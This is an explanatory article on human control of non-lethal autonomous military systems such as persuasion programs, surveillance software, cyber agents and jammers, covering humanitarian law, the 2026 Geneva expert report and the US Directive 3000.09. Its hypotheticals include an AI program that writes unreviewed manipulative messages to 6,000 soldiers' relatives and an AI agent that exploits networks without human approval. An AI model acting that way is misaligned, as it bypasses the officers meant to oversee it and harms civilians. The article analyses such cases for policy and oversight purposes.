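# Human control of non-lethal autonomous military systems: influence operations, intelligence collection and other non-kinetic uses

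## What human control means and which non-lethal systems raise the question

Human control of autonomous military systems concerns what people must decide, watch and answer for when armed forces hand a task to a machine. States have discussed it in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but almost entirely in relation to weapons that select a target and fire. Armed forces also give machines tasks that involve no shooting, such as persuading an audience, watching a city, breaking into a network or jamming a radio. These uses raise some of the same worries, but the rules on who must control them are far less developed.

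Two hypothetical cases show how the question of human control arises with both lethal and non-lethal systems. In one, an operator launches a drone over a stretch of road. Its sensors detect a shape and heat pattern that match a stored profile of an armoured vehicle, and the drone dives on it. In the other, an officer gives a program access to social media and leaked phone records and instructs it to get the soldiers of one brigade to surrender. The program identifies the soldiers' mothers, wives and brothers, picks 6,000 of them, and sends each a different message urging them to talk their soldier into surrendering. No person chose the vehicle or the 6,000 relatives, and no one read the messages before they were sent.

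The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, it objects to weapons like the drone partly because the person who switches one on cannot tell in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The user of the letter-writing program likewise cannot tell in advance whom it will write to, or exactly when and where. But the program applies no force to anyone, and much of law and policy depends on whether a system does.

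### Autonomy by function and by degree

A machine can be autonomous in one task and not in another, as when a drone flies itself but a person does the aiming. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* treats flight, navigation, surveillance and targeting as separate functions that software may take over in both armed and unarmed craft. The ICRC's most immediate concern is with two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it.

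The ICRC therefore defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence, so an ordinary landmine qualifies. The ICRC excludes aircraft that only navigate by themselves, as well as decision-support systems, the software that sorts information or recommends actions to a person who formally decides. The definition that states have negotiated in Geneva also depends on whether a system selects and engages targets. Under definitions like these, the letter-writing program is not an autonomous weapon, even if no one supervises it.

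A single function can be more or less autonomous, and engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, through the levels used for self-driving cars, to recent scales for AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that carries out a series of actions towards a goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes one of these agent scales. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the user's role. An operator directs all the work, a collaborator shares it, and a consultant gives advice while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs permission for something risky, and an observer only monitors.

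Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A highly capable persuasion program can still wait for an officer to approve every message, and a crude, single-purpose jammer can run unattended for a week. If they are right, an army cannot justify the absence of a human decision by pointing to how advanced its software is, because it could have kept that decision by accepting slower operation.

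### Where the person stands

Specialists usually describe supervision by where a person stands in relation to a "loop" of machine decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common definitions. A person *in* the loop approves each action, a person *on* the loop watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person *over* the loop sets the objective and later reviews how the system did overall.

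*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), drawing on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, treats the first two of these as different in kind, not just in degree. There is no output without the approver, while the supervisor stands outside the normal chain of events and can only correct what it produces. If the officer responsible for the 6,000 messages falls asleep, no messages go out if the officer is an approver, but all of them go out if the officer is a supervisor.

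Approval becomes difficult when there are many messages. At one minute per message, reading 6,000 messages takes 100 hours, and an officer under pressure to keep up will start approving messages without reading them. Supervision avoids that bottleneck but relies on vigilance, which people are bad at sustaining. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, collects evidence from air defence and aviation. Operators who think a system is reliable stop checking it. Operators who have seen it err may override it when it is right; the study's example is the US warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. People who have been idle for hours cannot grasp a crisis in seconds. The study attributes two incidents in 2003, in which the US Patriot air-defence system hit friendly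 forces, to this last failure. The commander in charge asked how anyone could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

That evidence comes from systems whose failures are sudden and visible, so it may overstate how well supervision works for persuasion or data collection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a supervisor needs some signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one. A missile crew at least has a radar track, but no alarm goes off when a message drives a frightened parent to do something dangerous. People can set the task and review results afterwards at any volume, but they then discover harm to individuals late.

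Human control also covers more than the person at the screen. Boulanin and colleagues sort the possible measures into three kinds:

- limits on the system itself, such as what it may target, where and for how long, with a way to switch it off;
- control of the surroundings, for example keeping civilians out of the area;
- interaction between person and machine, which includes supervision and the power to intervene.

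A fenced minefield has some control of the second kind and none of the third. Boulanin and colleagues judge that fences and warning signs failed to protect civilians from mines.

"Meaningful human control" is the usual term for the goal that people should understand, direct and answer for what an autonomous system does. The term has no agreed legal definition, and states have also proposed "appropriate" or "sufficient" human judgement or involvement. Philosophers have tried to define it more precisely, notably with a theory under which a system must track human reasons and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands them.

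### Four groups of non-lethal systems

A non-lethal system is one that was not designed to kill, but it may still cause deaths. *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations* describes Russian disinformation in Ukraine about evacuation times and routes, medical resources and aid, and attributes additional casualties to it. The term "non-lethal" also covers machines with little in common, so they are easier to discuss when grouped by what they act on.

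Some systems target **belief and will**. They include the letter-writing program, networks of false online personas and automated propaganda. Lawyers use the term "information operations", which *Foghorns of war* (Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha, 2023) defines as the use of information-related capabilities during military operations to influence the views, attitudes or behaviour of adversaries or civilians for strategic or military aims. The ICRC lists lasting psychological harm, incitement to violence and loss of access to essential services among the possible effects of harmful information.

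**Information-collection systems** watch, listen, intercept and sort. They range from a drone that chooses on its own where to look next to software that searches a population's phone records for suspicious patterns. The collection itself causes no physical harm, but the resulting information may be used to target a missile strike.

**Computers and networks.** These systems enter other computers to copy, alter or lock data, or to stop a service. An obvious example is an AI agent that finds a weakness in a network and exploits it without human approval.

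Physical devices that deter, jam or disable include radio jammers, dazzling lasers, and devices that use sound or electric shock to drive people back. Because they act directly on bodies and equipment, they are the non-lethal systems most similar to ordinary weapons.

Some systems fall into more than one category. A program that breaks into a phone network to send false air-raid warnings acts on both a computer and people's fears. It makes sense to ask about human control over both effects, since an officer who understands the intrusion may have no idea how a crowd will react to the warning.

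### What humanitarian law asks, and when

International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. Under common Article 2 of the Geneva Conventions, it applies between states as soon as a conflict breaks out, even if one side does not recognise a state of war. The CyberPeace Institute's *How does the legal and normative ecosystem relate to cyberattacks and operations* applies this rule to the war in Ukraine. For conflicts that involve armed groups rather than two states, the core treaty provision is common Article 3, according to the ICRC's *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2016). Humanitarian law does not cover much of what non-lethal systems do, because states also spy, hack and spread propaganda in peacetime.

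Inside an armed conflict, the next threshold is the word "attack". Article 49 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, reserves the word for "acts of violence against the adversary", and counts defensive violence as well as offensive. Three principles then do most of the work:

- *Distinction* requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects.
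- *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- *Precautions* oblige "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and to refrain if the harm would be excessive. The parties must also cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful and, where circumstances permit, warn civilians.

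Much of the legal case for human control rests on these duties to verify, weigh and cancel. The ICRC and Boulanin and colleagues argue that the law requires people to make those judgements and does not let them hand the task to a machine. If an act is not an attack, most of the duties that call for a person's judgement do not apply. Biggio and Kastelic (2026) write in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that a military operation below the threshold of an attack must still respect distinction, and that the parties must take "constant care" to spare civilians. But they add that psychological operations and espionage carried out by cyber means can be directed at the civilian population. So the program may single out 6,000 civilians with a soldier in the family and write to them without breaking the rule against targeting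 civilians.

The proportionality rule has a second gap, which would remain even if a court called the messages an attack. The rule covers only death, injury and damage to objects, so it omits fear and loss of privacy, though a lawyer might argue that "injury" includes serious mental harm.

States disagree about what effects a cyber operation must have to count as an attack. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention attack in their published positions on cyber operations. Six require that the operation be expected to cause physical harm. Twelve take a wider view that can include disabling a system without physically damaging it, and the positions of the other six are unclear. Many states also count foreseeable indirect harm. *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a collection of national positions kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, gives the example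 of intensive-care patients who die because a cyber operation on the power grid cuts their hospital's electricity.

The choice between these readings may determine whether anyone had to weigh the harm before using ransomware on a civilian network, but it changes almost nothing for persuasion and intelligence collection. Israel, which takes the restrictive view, holds that psychological warfare and certain types of electronic warfare have never counted as attacks. France takes the wide view but still does not count general intelligence-gathering or jamming an adversary's propaganda as attacks. Germany and Costa Rica, which also take the wide view, likewise exclude entering a network and copying its data. The exception in the CCDCOE collection is Pakistan, which lists using digital technologies to spread fear and chaos among civilians through disinformation as a form of cyber-attack that the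 law must forbid.

### Three answers

One answer is that existing law is enough. Its rules apply whatever the technology, so they bind a commander who uses a program as they bind one who uses a printing press. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha accept that humanitarian law does not prohibit a party from trying to influence civilians, even to turn them against their own side, but describe firm limits, including bans on encouraging war crimes and on threats of violence meant chiefly to terrorise civilians. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also obliges states to check the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", wording that can cover more than weapons. On this view, if a person may lawfully send a message, no further rule is needed for a program that sends it, and states should apply existing law.

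Others would extend the weapons rules to non-lethal systems. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limits the rest by target, area, duration and human supervision. Boulanin and colleagues also developed their control measures for weapons, but stress that none depends on a particular technology. If the core problem is that users cannot foresee whom a system will affect, there is reason to apply such limits to persuasion, surveillance and hacking too. Drafters would then have to decide what replaces "target" and "force" for systems that affect readers or data subjects without using force.

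The remaining answer is to write separate rules for each function, because a propaganda campaign, an archive of intercepted calls and a jammer go wrong in different ways and at different speeds. Part of the case for this has little to do with machines. An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, argues for revisiting the assumption that disinformation in war is generally permissible unless it amounts to perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by abusing their trust in legal protection. Such a rule would apply to human propagandists as well as programs, whereas a requirement that a named officer approve the list of recipients would apply only to those who automate. Supporters of separate rules may want either kind or both, and they would have to draft them differently for each of the four groups.

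## The 2026 Geneva text on lethal autonomous weapons

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting in Geneva under the CCW adopted a report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) that defines lethal autonomous weapon systems and lists measures for controlling them. The report is the obvious starting point for anyone who wants to extend weapons rules to persuasion, surveillance or hacking. It is not a treaty and creates no new obligations. Its measures apply only to systems that fit the definition in paragraph 25, and the experts spent much of their last week arguing about whether a machine must be able to kill to fit that definition.

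### How the experts reached a text

In 2023, the CCW's member states told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Governments that want a treaty and governments that oppose one could work on the same document because the mandate left the instrument's nature open, but the consensus rule meant that any of them could block it.

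The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text" at the second session of 2024 and kept revising it. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. When the final session opened on 31 August 2026, several parts of the definition were still unsettled. In den Bosch listed the open points that morning, including requests to add "the notion of lethality", according to the meeting transcripts (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

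The talks ended in a rush. In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on Thursday 3 September, read his understanding of paragraph 25 into the record on Friday, and then "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for letting a session run past its deadline. Delegates returned at 7.30 that evening to finish. The next day, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed to the text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

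### The definition in paragraph 25

Aurel Sari analyses the adopted wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Under that wording, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and technological components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening.

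The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), did not mention death in the main sentence of its definition, and "lethal" appeared only in the term being defined. A sub-paragraph kept a system in scope even if it could be used without killing, for example to destroy objects or injure people. An unmanned boat that can only fire nets into propellers could arguably have qualified. Under the adopted wording it probably does not, unless someone shows that disabling a ship in heavy seas can drown its crew.

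The adopted text still has a sub-paragraph on effects, and In den Bosch explained on the last day how it fits with the new wording. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, including the manner of engagement. Neither the purpose the system was designed for nor its primary function matters; the group considered proposals based on either criterion and did not adopt them. A drone with a machine gun is therefore in scope even on a mission to shoot out tyres, because it could kill, while a machine that cannot kill is out of scope however it is used.

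Almost any physical weapon can kill, though. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe that whether a household hammer is lethal depends on its use, and that designers of "less lethal" weapons generally cannot guarantee that no one will die. If so, the loss-of-life wording excludes few physical weapons and mainly excludes systems that jam, hack or persuade.

The wording is not entirely clear even for those systems. Lundgren and Wood object that the Geneva definition is far too broad, because a system that attacks only equipment is still "capable of" causing death when debris falls on an inhabited area. If such indirect deaths count, so might deaths caused when a jammer disrupts an aircraft's navigation or malware cuts a hospital's power. In den Bosch's recorded understandings do not address how direct the link between a system and a death must be.

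Sari is more concerned with the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which limited the definition to parts that a weapon needs in order to work. A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so under those drafts the station was not part of the weapon. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the roles may change from hour to hour. Sari argues that with the new phrase the definition could cover all of these, including equipment that is not itself a weapon, which states might then have to put through legal review. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Sari doubts this with good reason, because a sensor can operate together with a weapon that does not need it.

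Paragraph 25 also excludes a system if the people responsible for the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". In den Bosch's example of such a group was a particular formation that those people had identified. If they choose only a category of target and the machine selects which members to engage, the system stays in scope.

### The dispute over "lethal"

South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence, according to the United Nations transcript of 31 August. Its delegate argued that the group's mandate concerns *lethal* weapons in the plain meaning of the word, and that the addition would do no harm as long as the sub-paragraph on non-lethal use stayed. Israel welcomed the phrase the next day, and Greece called lethality a crucial element. Germany could accept the phrase if the sub-paragraph stayed. Japan supported it on the understanding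 that weapons which cause no loss of life would remain covered.

The objections were mostly legal. Panama pointed out that the term "lethal" has no basis in humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property. Denmark similarly said that the rules on means and methods of warfare contain no test of lethality. The CCW's own history supports them, since one of its protocols bans lasers designed to blind people, not to kill them. Ireland feared that adding the word would endanger the compromise the chair had built around the sub-paragraph. New Zealand was wary of the word, but suggested that if it went in, the text should make clear that it referred to what the weapon can do and not to each use of it.

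Belgium's objection to the words "with lethal force" bears most directly on non-lethal systems. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, its delegate warned that the words would add a criterion and could exclude weapons that are not in themselves deadly or kinetic, giving cyber weapons and "less than lethal" weapons as examples. Belgium, Norway, Canada and Denmark could accept a Swiss proposal to write only "with force". But even Belgium was arguing to cover things it already regarded as weapons, and it did not mention propaganda or intelligence collection.

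In den Bosch said he would think about describing the potential effect instead, and the adopted phrase does this. It avoids the words "lethal force", but the test is still whether the system can cause a death, so Belgium's concern about cyber weapons remains. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a disarmament group's account of the September 2025 session, quotes an earlier draft that also used a capability test, in which "lethal" referred to "the capacity to cause death to a person". The chair dropped that explanation from later drafts, but a version of the idea returned in the main sentence in 2026.

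### Judgement, control and limits

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons and listed five measures by which states should ensure it:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses what the law requires;
- effects that the users can anticipate and control, with limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements;
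- mission parameters that the system cannot significantly change without a person, even by learning as it operates;
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

The July 2026 draft dropped the last measure, the limit on targets. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore it, worded as "military objectives by nature". The ICRC reasoned that tanks, radars and warships are always military, whereas a bus that carries soldiers may be purely civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. That ban would be awkward to extend to influence operations, because they are all aimed at people and a literal version would prohibit every autonomous one.

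In den Bosch suggested in August that the limit on the number of engagements be deleted as well. Turkey agreed, arguing that nobody can sensibly fix that number in advance when many platforms operate together. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, replied that a system allowed to carry out unlimited engagements seemed neither lawful nor acceptable. The limit would have been one of the more useful ones to adapt for the program that writes to soldiers' families, since it would have capped the number of people the program could contact.

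In den Bosch also changed the main requirement, reversing "human judgement and control" into "control and human judgement". The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that he used the new order when he presented the adopted report to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference. The American delegation wanted the change because, its delegate said, the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and weapons have for decades contained automated controls that give effect to human judgements. On this view, a person must do the judging, but a machine may do much of the controlling. The United Kingdom also preferred the new order. Stop Killer Robots insisted that control, like judgement, is something people do.

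The legal scope also narrowed. In December the aim was compliance with "international law, in particular" humanitarian law. The United States and Turkey objected to so wide a reference, and In den Bosch described the adopted requirement as serving compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". This may change little for missiles, but it could matter a good deal for surveillance or persuasion, because privacy and freedom of opinion are mainly covered by human rights law, and governments may argue over how much of that law the phrase includes. The American delegate also said that any use of a lethal autonomous weapon is necessarily an attack. If that is right, the requirement was written for the rules on attacks, which do not apply to most persuasion and intelligence collection.

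In den Bosch removed another paragraph altogether, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. The paragraph would have restrained states from making, stockpiling or transferring systems that no one could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties.

Before the adoption, Turkey put its reading of the whole text on record. It said that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control. It also read the measure on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person has already authorised. Extending these measures to other systems would therefore mean extending what at least one of the adopting states regards as a restatement of existing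 law.

### Four systems against the definition

The letter-writing program, an influence agent, certainly selects targets. Its officer named a brigade, and the program picked 6,000 relatives. On In den Bosch's reading, that is a category and not a "specific group", so the exclusion does not apply. Whether the program "engages" those targets depends on what the word means. Lundgren and Wood think a chatbot that chooses online users and posts messages tailored to them could count as selecting and engaging targets under the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon.

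The program is not a weapon, at least in the ordinary sense of the word, and it very probably does not meet the definition's loss-of-life requirement either. A mother who reads a false message and drives towards the front may die, but only after making a choice of her own. If the message counted as an engagement that results in loss of life, the definition would also cover a good deal of ordinary wartime propaganda.

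Surveillance software that watches a city and flags suspected fighters identifies people and may select them, but it does not engage them, so on its own it falls outside the definition in paragraph 25. If its output goes straight to a drone that fires without human intervention, the software may be a component "operating together" with a weapon, and Sari's argument would bring it within the definition. If an officer must approve each strike, the whole combination falls outside the definition because a person intervenes, even if the officer approves everything the software proposes.

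Whether a cyber agent is in scope depends on what it can reach. An agent that can open the valves of a chemical plant can kill people, while one that can only copy files from a ministry's server cannot. A general-purpose agent that finds its own way into whatever network its user names could do either, so whether it can kill depends partly on the target it is given. Since purpose does not matter, a strict reader could put such an agent in scope even when an army uses it only to spy. It would still have to be a weapon or contain one. Belgium spoke of "cyber weapons" as if software could qualify, but paragraph 25's main sentence does not define the term.

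A jammer might automatically detect and block the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Such a device identifies and selects a target, and a soldier would readily say that it engages one. Whether it is a weapon is debatable, and whether it can cause a death depends on what it jams. A small camera drone will land or drift away, but a crewed aircraft that loses its navigation in cloud may crash.

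A cruder jammer that blocks satellite navigation across a whole valley may kill more people, for instance by sending an ambulance helicopter off course. Yet it could fall outside the definition because it is indiscriminate and does not identify or select anything. Lundgren and Wood note that many jamming attacks work like this, denying a capability over an area without aiming at any one platform.

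Of the four, the jammer and the cyber agent could plausibly meet the definition, provided that "weapon" can mean a transmitter or a piece of software and that indirect deaths count. Surveillance is covered only as part of something else. Persuasion falls outside the definition on any ordinary reading, so extending the Geneva measures to it would require new wording as well as a generous interpretation.

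### A definition built from modules

Lundgren and Wood propose instead to stop looking for one definition. They criticise the usual kind, mainly using the US Defense Department's as an example, for being so broad that it can cover both a missile-armed drone and a chatbot. They call this "clearly not helpful". They also criticise Taddeo and Blanchard's narrower 2022 definition, which requires kinetic force against a physical entity. It leaves out jamming, cyber attacks and highly targeted information warfare, all of which can matter a great deal to a military operation.

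The text first defines an *autonomous system* as a machine-based system that, once someone has activated it and if it is working properly, can find and carry out processes towards a human-set goal without human input at the time. An *autonomous weapon system* is a machine-based weapon system that can identify, select and engage targets under the same conditions. The term "machine-based" excludes attack dogs and human soldiers. The phrase "if properly functioning" means that a weapon stays subject to regulation while it is broken.

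Both definitions are deliberately minimal. Drafters add the modules that a rule needs, such as the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, whether the system is meant to kill, and whether it is directed at people or objects. Other modules cover swarms, explosive force, electronic warfare, cyber operations, and information or cognitive warfare, a contested term for efforts to change how people think and not only what they believe. Using this template, a drafter might define the letter-writing program as a machine-based system for information warfare that is highly autonomous in choosing recipients and in writing and sending messages, is directed at individuals, and is not expected to cause death.

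This example leaves out the word "weapon". Lundgren and Wood allow for that, because a drafter can start with just an autonomous system and add that someone uses it to engage or attack people, objects or capabilities. This approach seems better for persuasion programs, because a government could accept limits on them without first conceding that a letter is a weapon.

They argue that drafters should have the option of including information and cognitive warfare in a definition of autonomous weapons, because language models now make it cheap to run influence operations on a very large scale with no person involved in each exchange. They expect some readers to object to the idea, and they do not insist on it. One reason is that they judge a definition by how well it suits its purpose, and they think a very broad one suits only the most basic norms. Another is that they want a definition to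 leave open whether a system is lawful or desirable, and they decline to argue for or against any particular system.

The modular scheme has weaknesses. Lundgren and Wood suggest that lethality can perhaps be ruled out for systems that operate purely in the electromagnetic spectrum, in computer networks or in the information domain. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that electronic warfare creates real risks to people through failed navigation. Diplomats also need one scope clause for each treaty. The scheme would help them write separate instruments for jammers and for propaganda, but the states that fought over "with lethal force" would presumably fight just as hard over whether to include the lethality module.

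### The Review Conference

The experts' report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and fundamental changes, and argued that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

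The conference met from 16 to 20 November and did not open those negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), states instead agreed that the expert group will continue to work on an instrument until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be legally binding.

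States can use that time to reopen the definition. Turkey stressed before the adoption that paragraph 25 does not prejudge future understandings, and the December draft had expressly allowed for later changes, including the exclusion of whole types of system. Belgium could try again to ensure that the definition covers cyber and less-lethal weapons, and Israel or Greece could press for a narrower text.

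## The US directive on weapon autonomy and wider rules on military AI

The United States had a rule on autonomous weapons before states began to discuss them in Geneva. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Unlike the Geneva text, the directive binds American commanders and weapon developers, although the Pentagon can rewrite it or waive parts of it. It covers some kinds of non-lethal force but leaves out nearly every system used for persuasion, intelligence collection or hacking.

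The January 2023 version of the directive may soon be replaced. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as still pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to consult.

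### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) mainly requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said that no single level suits every weapon and every kind of fighting. It added that judgement does not require manual control, because a person can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets. On this reading, an officer who sends a drone to attack armoured vehicles on one stretch of road has exercised judgement if they understand what the drone is likely to do there.

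Other clauses make the requirement more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the period and area that its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off and a display that shows the system's status. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

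Most of these clauses aim to make the weapon predictable. They do not require a person to approve each shot, and they do not ban any category of weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

Some of this would transfer easily to the program that writes to soldiers' families. An officer could set an end date and a list of permitted towns, and the program could stop and ask the officer before going outside those limits. The words "use of force" would not fit, however. The directive's guidelines are meant to prevent an "unintended engagement", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Sending a message to the wrong mother is a similar mistake, but it involves no force.

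### The senior review

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first stage, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

At the first stage, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, that there is a credible plan for testing, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second stage, they look for evidence that the weapon performs as planned under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings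 change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. An equivalent rule for persuasion programs would often require new reviews, because replacing the underlying language model could change whom a program chooses and what it writes.

The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from this review, including supervised defences that intercept incoming missiles to protect a base or a crewed ship. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive distinguishes a specific group of targets from a category of target in the same way as the chair's explanation of the Geneva text does.

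The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a provision on this waiver policy among the notable AI sections of the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force" applied by a weapon system. It therefore covers the boat that can only fire nets into propellers, although that boat probably falls outside the Geneva definition. The same section excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and all systems that are not weapon systems. It gives no reasons for these exclusions, but one of the drafters has explained the exclusion of cyberspace capabilities.

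Paul Scharre, who led the group that wrote the 2012 version, recalled in his book *Army of None* (2018) that the drafters left out cyber operations because they expected that including them would involve so many more offices that the department might never agree on a policy, not because they thought autonomous cyberweapons unimportant. There are also substantive reasons to treat cyber operations separately. They have their own approval procedures, many of them secret, and a geographic limit means little for code that moves between networks.

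Scharre's reason explains why the drafters postponed the problem in 2012, but it hardly justifies leaving the gap open now that the Army plans AI agents for cyber operations. It is also odd that a robot that fires rubber bullets at people it has selected needs approval from senior officials under the directive, while software that could open the gates of a dam does not. Other approval procedures may well cover the software, but none of the directive's requirements on testing, displays and human judgement would apply to it.

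The exclusion of **unarmed platforms** follows more naturally from the directive's purpose. A reconnaissance drone that chooses where to look cannot cause an unintended engagement by itself, because it has no weapon to fire. The armed forces also operate many types of unarmed craft, and having three senior officials review each type twice would be slow. The exclusion causes difficulty when someone acts on what a drone reports. For example, an artillery unit might fire on a bus that the drone misidentified as a troop carrier, and the directive would not cover the drone.

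Whether the directive covers software for finding targets depends on whether the software belongs to a weapon system. If it does, and an operator still selects the targets, the directive treats functions such as identifying potential targets, cueing them to the operator and ranking them as semi-autonomous. These functions must meet the general requirements but do not need the senior review. Software that only supplies intelligence to a headquarters may not belong to any weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the revised directive should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. That would bring much of the software behind a strike under the directive, but not surveillance done for other purposes, such as mapping who knows whom in an occupied city.

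The last exclusion, for systems that are not weapons, covers the letter-writing program. The drafters had no particular need to discuss persuasion, since a weapons policy would not normally include leaflets or broadcasts. This exclusion is the hardest to remove by amendment, because the Pentagon would first have to define messages as weapons or change the directive's subject.

An autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer that blocks a drone's radio link, does not need the senior review. The directive still applies to it, so its designers must test it and allow for human judgement. It is probably exempt from the review because the effect usually ends when the jamming stops, nobody is the target, and a jammer may have to react faster than a person can.

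The exemption does not cover force against people. A device that picks individuals out of a crowd and drives them back with painful sound would need senior approval, even though it is designed not to kill. This distinction is sensible, but it can miss indirect effects because it depends only on the target and the type of force. For example, a jammer aimed at satellite navigation receivers acts only on equipment, but it could affect the receiver in an ambulance helicopter. A careful reviewer might refuse to classify the jamming as non-lethal if a crash was foreseeable, but the directive does not specify how indirect a consequence can be before a developer no longer has to consider it.

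### American rules for the excluded systems

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles that cover its AI generally, including systems outside the directive. The directive reproduces these principles. Personnel must use appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for what they deploy. They must understand the technology well enough for its purpose and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An officer running a persuasion program must meet these requirements, but no panel has to confirm this before the program starts.

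Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covers an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog. Officials told the watchdog that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow its own guidelines. Since compliance is a problem even for weapons, a general principle with no review attached may have little effect on a program that nobody classes as dangerous.

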